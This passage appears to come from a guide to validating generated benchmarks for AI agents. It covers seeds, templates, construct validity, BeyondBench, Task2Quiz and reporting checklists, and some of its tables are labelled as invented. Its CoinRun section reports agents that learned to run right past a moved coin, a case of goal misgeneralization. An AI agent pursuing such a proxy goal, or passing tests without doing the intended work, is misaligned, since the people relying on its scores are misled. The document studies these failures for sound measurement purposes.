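| New seeds | Names, events and times | The agent doesn't rely on remembered answers | Methods practiced on the same templates |
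| New templates | The kind of problem, such as a missing travel gap instead of a double booking | The agent can solve related problems it could not practice | Patterns in all of one author's templates, such as exactly one fault per calendar |
| New generator | Another team's calendars, instructions and checker | The agent doesn't rely on one author's patterns | Features that generated calendars share but real ones lack |

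New templates or a new generator may also be harder than the originals. To allow for this, the tester can give all the tests to both the trained model and an earlier version from before the training, if one is available. These invented results show how that might look:

| Test | Before training | After training | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training instances | 70% | 97% | 27 points |
| New seeds | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
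| New templates | 69% | 78% | 9 points |
| New generator | 64% | 66% | 2 points |

The trained model has mainly learned to solve the public templates. It generalizes very well as measured by its generalization gap, which is only 2 points, but most of its advantage disappears with new templates, and almost all of it with a new generator. If the advantage had stayed near 25 points throughout, the training would have taught a more general scheduling skill.

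New templates are the practical choice for most testers. They can write all the templates together, then choose at random which to publish and which to keep private. If they instead hold back the most interesting templates, the private set may be harder.

Small effects are difficult to detect this way. Suppose success rates vary between templates as much as they did in Enevoldsen and colleagues' mathematics test. With 40 public and 20 private templates and 20 instances of each, the difference between one agent's two scores has a standard error of 6.3 points. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 330 templates of each kind. Comparing the agent with its earlier version should help, because some of the variation between templates affects both versions equally and cancels out.

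A new generator takes more work, since someone has to write and check another program. It is most useful if a different team writes it without studying the original code, because the original author may repeat old habits. Private templates and generators, like secret seeds, protect the test only until the tester publishes them.

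## What a score says about ability outside the generator

An agent that has never trained on the calendar generator may solve its calendars and still manage a real office's calendar badly. Educational testers treat this as a question of *construct validity*, or how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended ability. Messick stresses in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from scores, not of the test itself. A calendar score could be good evidence about how an agent will handle one company's double bookings but poor evidence about its ability to plan.

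### Two ways to miss the intended ability

Messick describes two main threats to construct validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, scores also depend on something other than that ability. This can make a test too hard for some people, as when poor readers fail a test of subject knowledge because the wording is difficult. It can also make a test too easy, as when a question's format gives away the answer or a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test.

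Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the purpose of the test. Requiring the agent to track forty events without code makes scheduling judgment harder to measure, but the requirement belongs in the test if the agent will have to work without code.

A program has to write and grade every task in a generated test, so these tests tend to leave out work that is hard to generate or grade automatically. For example, a program can easily check that two meetings no longer overlap, but not whether moving the one with an unhappy client was tactful. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to 1,016 occupations and found that the benchmarks substantially underrepresent management and legal work. Many of those tasks are handwritten, so the difficulty of generating and grading such work can explain only part of the gap.

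A grader can also fail to check part of a task that the test includes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a METR study which found that software maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the repairs that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests.

Running more instances doesn't help with either problem. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that such faults change the expected score, not just its variance. If a calendar test leaves out half of the job, running another 10,000 calendars will only measure the half it covers more precisely.

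Designers can widen a test by starting from a list of what people do at work instead of from what is easy to program. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) generates agent tests from O\*NET, a US government catalog of occupations and their tasks. Designers can then see more easily what a test leaves out, although some tasks in the catalog will still be hard to grade automatically.

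### The coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, the running and jumping game, the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels until the agents reached the coin reliably (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The researchers then placed the coin at random reachable spots on new levels. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called *goal misgeneralization*: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

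A success rate alone could hide this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin on 59.13% of levels, but a simple baseline agent got it on 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was less likely to die or get stuck.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin by making the wall passable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

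Other constants misled agents in the same way. One agent learned to find a yellow line in generated mazes. When the researchers offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another learned to open chests in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

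More levels of the same kind can't reveal the problem. Suppose that a generator varies the features *x* but always gives the feature *z* the value *z*₀. If the correct strategy is *f*(*x*, *z*), an agent can use the shortcut

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, *z*₀).

"Go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same action on every instance the generator can produce, so testing on more seeds cannot show which strategy an agent has learned. Varying the terrain and enemies teaches the agent to cope with them, but both strategies still earn the same reward.

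Varying the feature that was held constant does help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But the amount of variation needed depends on the game. In a maze with the reward near the upper right corner, agents kept relying on that location until the reward could appear across quite a large area.

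A test needs more than 2% of its instances to break a constant, though that share may be enough for training. At 2%, about 45% of test forms with 40 instances will contain no such instances, and an agent that fails all of them will lose only two points on average. The tester should therefore generate, for each constant, a separate set of instances that break it, and report each set's score separately. Ten constants require only ten extra sets, but changing one constant at a time will miss shortcuts that depend on two of them together.

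An agent that has learned to expect exactly one clash per calendar may stop after its first repair, or move a meeting in a calendar where nothing is wrong. Testing it on calendars with no clash and with three clashes would reveal both habits. An agent that has never seen the generator can't have learned these habits from it, but its score still provides no evidence of how it handles calendars without a clash.

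### What BeyondBench's puzzles measure

Srivastava and colleagues designed BeyondBench to measure reasoning with 44 generated tasks. The 29 easy tasks include arithmetic and counting, the five medium ones are about number sequences, and the ten hard ones include Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks one at a time. The medium and hard tasks come in 117 variations. A program finds every correct answer to each instance, so the grader can accept any of them.

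The team tested 101 models, and ran three of them with and without tools:

| Model | Tools | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 97.3% | 81.6% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 96.0% | 79.6% | 69.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 96.2% | 80.0% | 69.9% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | No | 88.4% | 61.6% | 50.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | No | 91.7% | 64.4% | 41.4% | 65.8% |
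| GPT-5 nano | No | 58.3% | 33.6% | 22.3% | 38.1% |

The three models score within two points of each other with tools, but GPT-5 leads GPT-5 nano by almost 29 points without them. As in the calendar test, the tools seem to change which ability the puzzles measure. A model that can run code mainly has to write a program, while one without code has to track its progress through a long procedure, such as the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves of a Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Neither score is the "true" measure of reasoning, but the scores with tools are more relevant to a company whose agents can run code.

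The average also depends on how the designers weighted the tasks. They gave each group the same weight, so the five sequence tasks together count as much as the 29 easy ones. If every task counted equally, GPT-5's score without tools would be about 77% instead of 67%.

Averaging across the groups can also hide differences in ability. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 55% on sequences, compared with 46% for the ordinary version, but only 13% on the hard puzzles, compared with 34%. Their overall averages, 48% and 53%, show neither difference clearly. Part of the gap on hard puzzles may reflect formatting rather than reasoning, because only 78% of the mathematical version's answers there were in an accepted format, compared with over 99% of the ordinary version's.

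Srivastava and colleagues note that models scoring over 90% on public tests such as GSM8K score only about 50% on their generated tasks, and conclude that public tests overestimate reasoning. But the generated tasks include puzzles such as Sudoku, which are not new versions of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other without having memorized anything.

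Puzzle sizes also vary between models, because the generator limits each puzzle to what the model has room to write out. A model that can write 32,000 tokens gets towers of up to eight disks, while one with a limit of 128,000 could get ten. Two models with the same score may therefore have solved puzzles of different sizes.

### Completing a task and understanding the environment

An agent can also complete a task without learning much about its environment. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* with a method called Task2Quiz. They generated 30 text-based worlds with rooms, locked doors and objects. Agents carried out 224 tasks in these worlds, then answered 1,967 questions about the worlds, such as where an object was or which key opened a lock.

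| Model | Tasks completed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The model that completed the fewest tasks did best on the questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that success at tasks is a poor guide to understanding. They suggest that agents finish tasks with as few steps as possible and so never discover, for example, that a box is locked.

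However, the quiz was not the same for every model, because the correct answer to a question becomes "not answerable" if the agent never had the chance to discover the fact. This avoids penalizing agents for things they could not have seen, but it may favor agents that explore little. Suppose two agents get half of the answerable questions right and 90% of the unanswerable ones. If 10% of the questions are unanswerable for the first agent and 40% for the second, they score 54% and 66%, although they are equally good at remembering what they saw. Comparing the models only on questions that all of them could answer would show whether this explains Qwen3-32B's lead.

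*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests understanding through actions. Agents explore a small grid world without a goal, then face a changed version of it. They may have to notice when its rules change or plan how to reach a given arrangement of the grid. The 517 human participants did substantially better than five leading models of the time.

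A tester doesn't always need to measure understanding. If a company only wants its double bookings fixed, an agent that fixes them and remembers nothing about the calendar is good enough. Understanding matters more if the tester wants to predict what the agent will do when the office or its rules change.

### Do generated tests predict realistic work?

To measure directly how well a score on a generated test predicts ability elsewhere, researchers would have to give many agents both the test and real work of the same kind. Very little of the published evidence comes from studies like this. *SynAE* (2026) observes that most studies of synthetic benchmark quality have looked at ordinary language tasks, not at agents.

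*InfiniteWeb* (2026) compares two agents on generated websites and on OSWorld, a handwritten test of computer use. Agent S2 scored 14.1% on the generated sites and 27.3% on OSWorld, while UI-TARS scored 7.4% and 24.5%. Agent S2 did better on both tests, but the scores on the generated sites would have been poor predictions of the OSWorld scores. The matching order is also weak evidence that the tests are related, because two unrelated tests would rank two agents the same way about half the time.

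*lmgame-Bench* (2025) compares eight models' scores on games with their scores on 20 established benchmarks. Scores on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlated with results in mathematics and coding, while scores on a courtroom game correlated with language skills. Different games therefore seem to draw on different abilities, but eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. An observed correlation of .70 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to .94 with eight models, and .52 to .82 with fifty.

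The best available evidence on whether several tests predict better than one is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), though most of its tests are not generated. The study covers 96 model configurations scored on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. Zhu predicted each of those four from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in scores. A summary that kept three separate dimensions explained 81%, but this advantage disappeared with a different type of prediction model. A varied set of generators might similarly predict work a little better than a single overall score, but nobody has shown this.

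A model's release date and size alone explained 46% of the variation. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two tests correlate. A generated test could therefore predict performance on real work well across three years of models and still be little help in choosing between two models released in the same month.

Improving a test doesn't necessarily make it a better predictor. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that revised versions of commonsense tests ranked models much as the originals had, and were not substantially better at predicting performance on related practical tasks.

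### From new instances to a general capability

Messick describes an approach to validation that writes out the argument behind an interpretation and looks for evidence for each assumption. To get from "this agent solves new instances" to "this agent has the general capability", a tester needs seven premises:

1. The instances were new to the agent. This holds if the tester drew a secret seed after training ended and kept the answers out of reach.
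2. The score is close to the agent's average over everything the generator can produce. This holds if there are enough templates and instances, and a confidence interval shows how close it is.
3. A pass means that the agent did the task. This depends on the grader, and the tester can check it by replaying wrong solutions and reading records of the runs.
4. The agent passed by using the intended ability. This failed in CoinRun, and it can fail for any agent that has practiced on the templates. New seeds can't test it because they leave the constants in place.
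5. The generated tasks cover the whole ability. This may hold for "fixing double bookings in this software", but it is unlikely to hold for "planning" or "office work".
6. The agent does as well in real conditions as in the generated environment. Only a comparison with real work can establish this. As *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) puts it for robots, a simulated score stands for real performance "only once it agrees with real trials".
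7. An agent with this ability has other abilities too. This is what makes the capability general.

Randomization supports the first two premises, but it does little for the others unless the designer also uses it to vary features that would otherwise be constant.

Zhu's data support the last premise. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of .79. Success on a test is therefore evidence that a model is good at other things, if nobody has tuned the model for that test.

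But the correlation describes how models have differed so far, and tuning can break it. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks and found that one general ability, closely related to model size, explained much of the pattern in scores. On a test of following instructions, however, the part of the score that this ability did not explain depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model. Training on a public generator could break the correlation in the same way.

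### Claims that a generated test can support

A tester who can't defend all seven premises can still make useful claims:

- The agent solves a certain share of the instances from this generator, with these tools and limits.
- One agent does better than another on the same instances.
- The agent's success doesn't depend on particular names, times or other features that the tester varied.
- The agent can't yet do a certain kind of task reliably, because it failed many solvable instances with enough time and suitable tools.

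Results on generated tasks can refute a much broader claim about ability. For example, repeated failures on ordinary room clashes would disprove the claim that an agent can manage any calendar, but success on every generated calendar would not prove it.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests agents in synthetic booking, order and ledger systems. It treats these as a controlled setting and states that larger production systems need their own evaluation.

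### What a report should state

Many benchmarks come with little evidence of what their scores mean. According to Zhu, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Checklists now exist, such as the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which according to *OpenGameEval* (2026) covers the validity of the tasks, the validity of the grading and the reporting. For a generated test, a report should include at least the following:

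| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The range of every variable and how often each value occurs | The score is an average with these weights |
| The features that never vary | The agent may rely on them |
| The parts of the job that the test leaves out | Readers may otherwise assume that the score covers them |
| The generator's version, the seeds and the date of the draw | Others can rebuild the instances and check that they are newer than the agent's training |
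| Tools, time limits and token limits | They can change which ability the test measures |
| The numbers of templates, instances and runs, with intervals | Readers need to know whether the interval allows for new templates or only new instances |
| Any known training on the generator | Practice can raise the score without improving other work |
| Any comparison with real work | Without one, the score applies only to the generated environment |

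One seed is rarely enough. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of single runs got the same verdict with all three seeds, although average scores were very stable. Srivastava and colleagues published the seed they used for all their experiments (42), so later tests with their generator need new seeds.

For a calendar test with 100 templates, two calendars from each and the invented variances used earlier, a short report might read:

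"The agent solved 70% of 200 generated calendars (95% interval 63% to 77%, allowing for the choice of templates). Each calendar covered one working week, with 12 to 40 events and exactly one clash. On a separate set of calendars without a clash, the agent made an unnecessary change 30% of the time. It could run code but not search the web. We drew the seeds on the day of the test and have since published them. We don't know whether the agent had trained on this generator, and we have not compared these results with work on real calendars."
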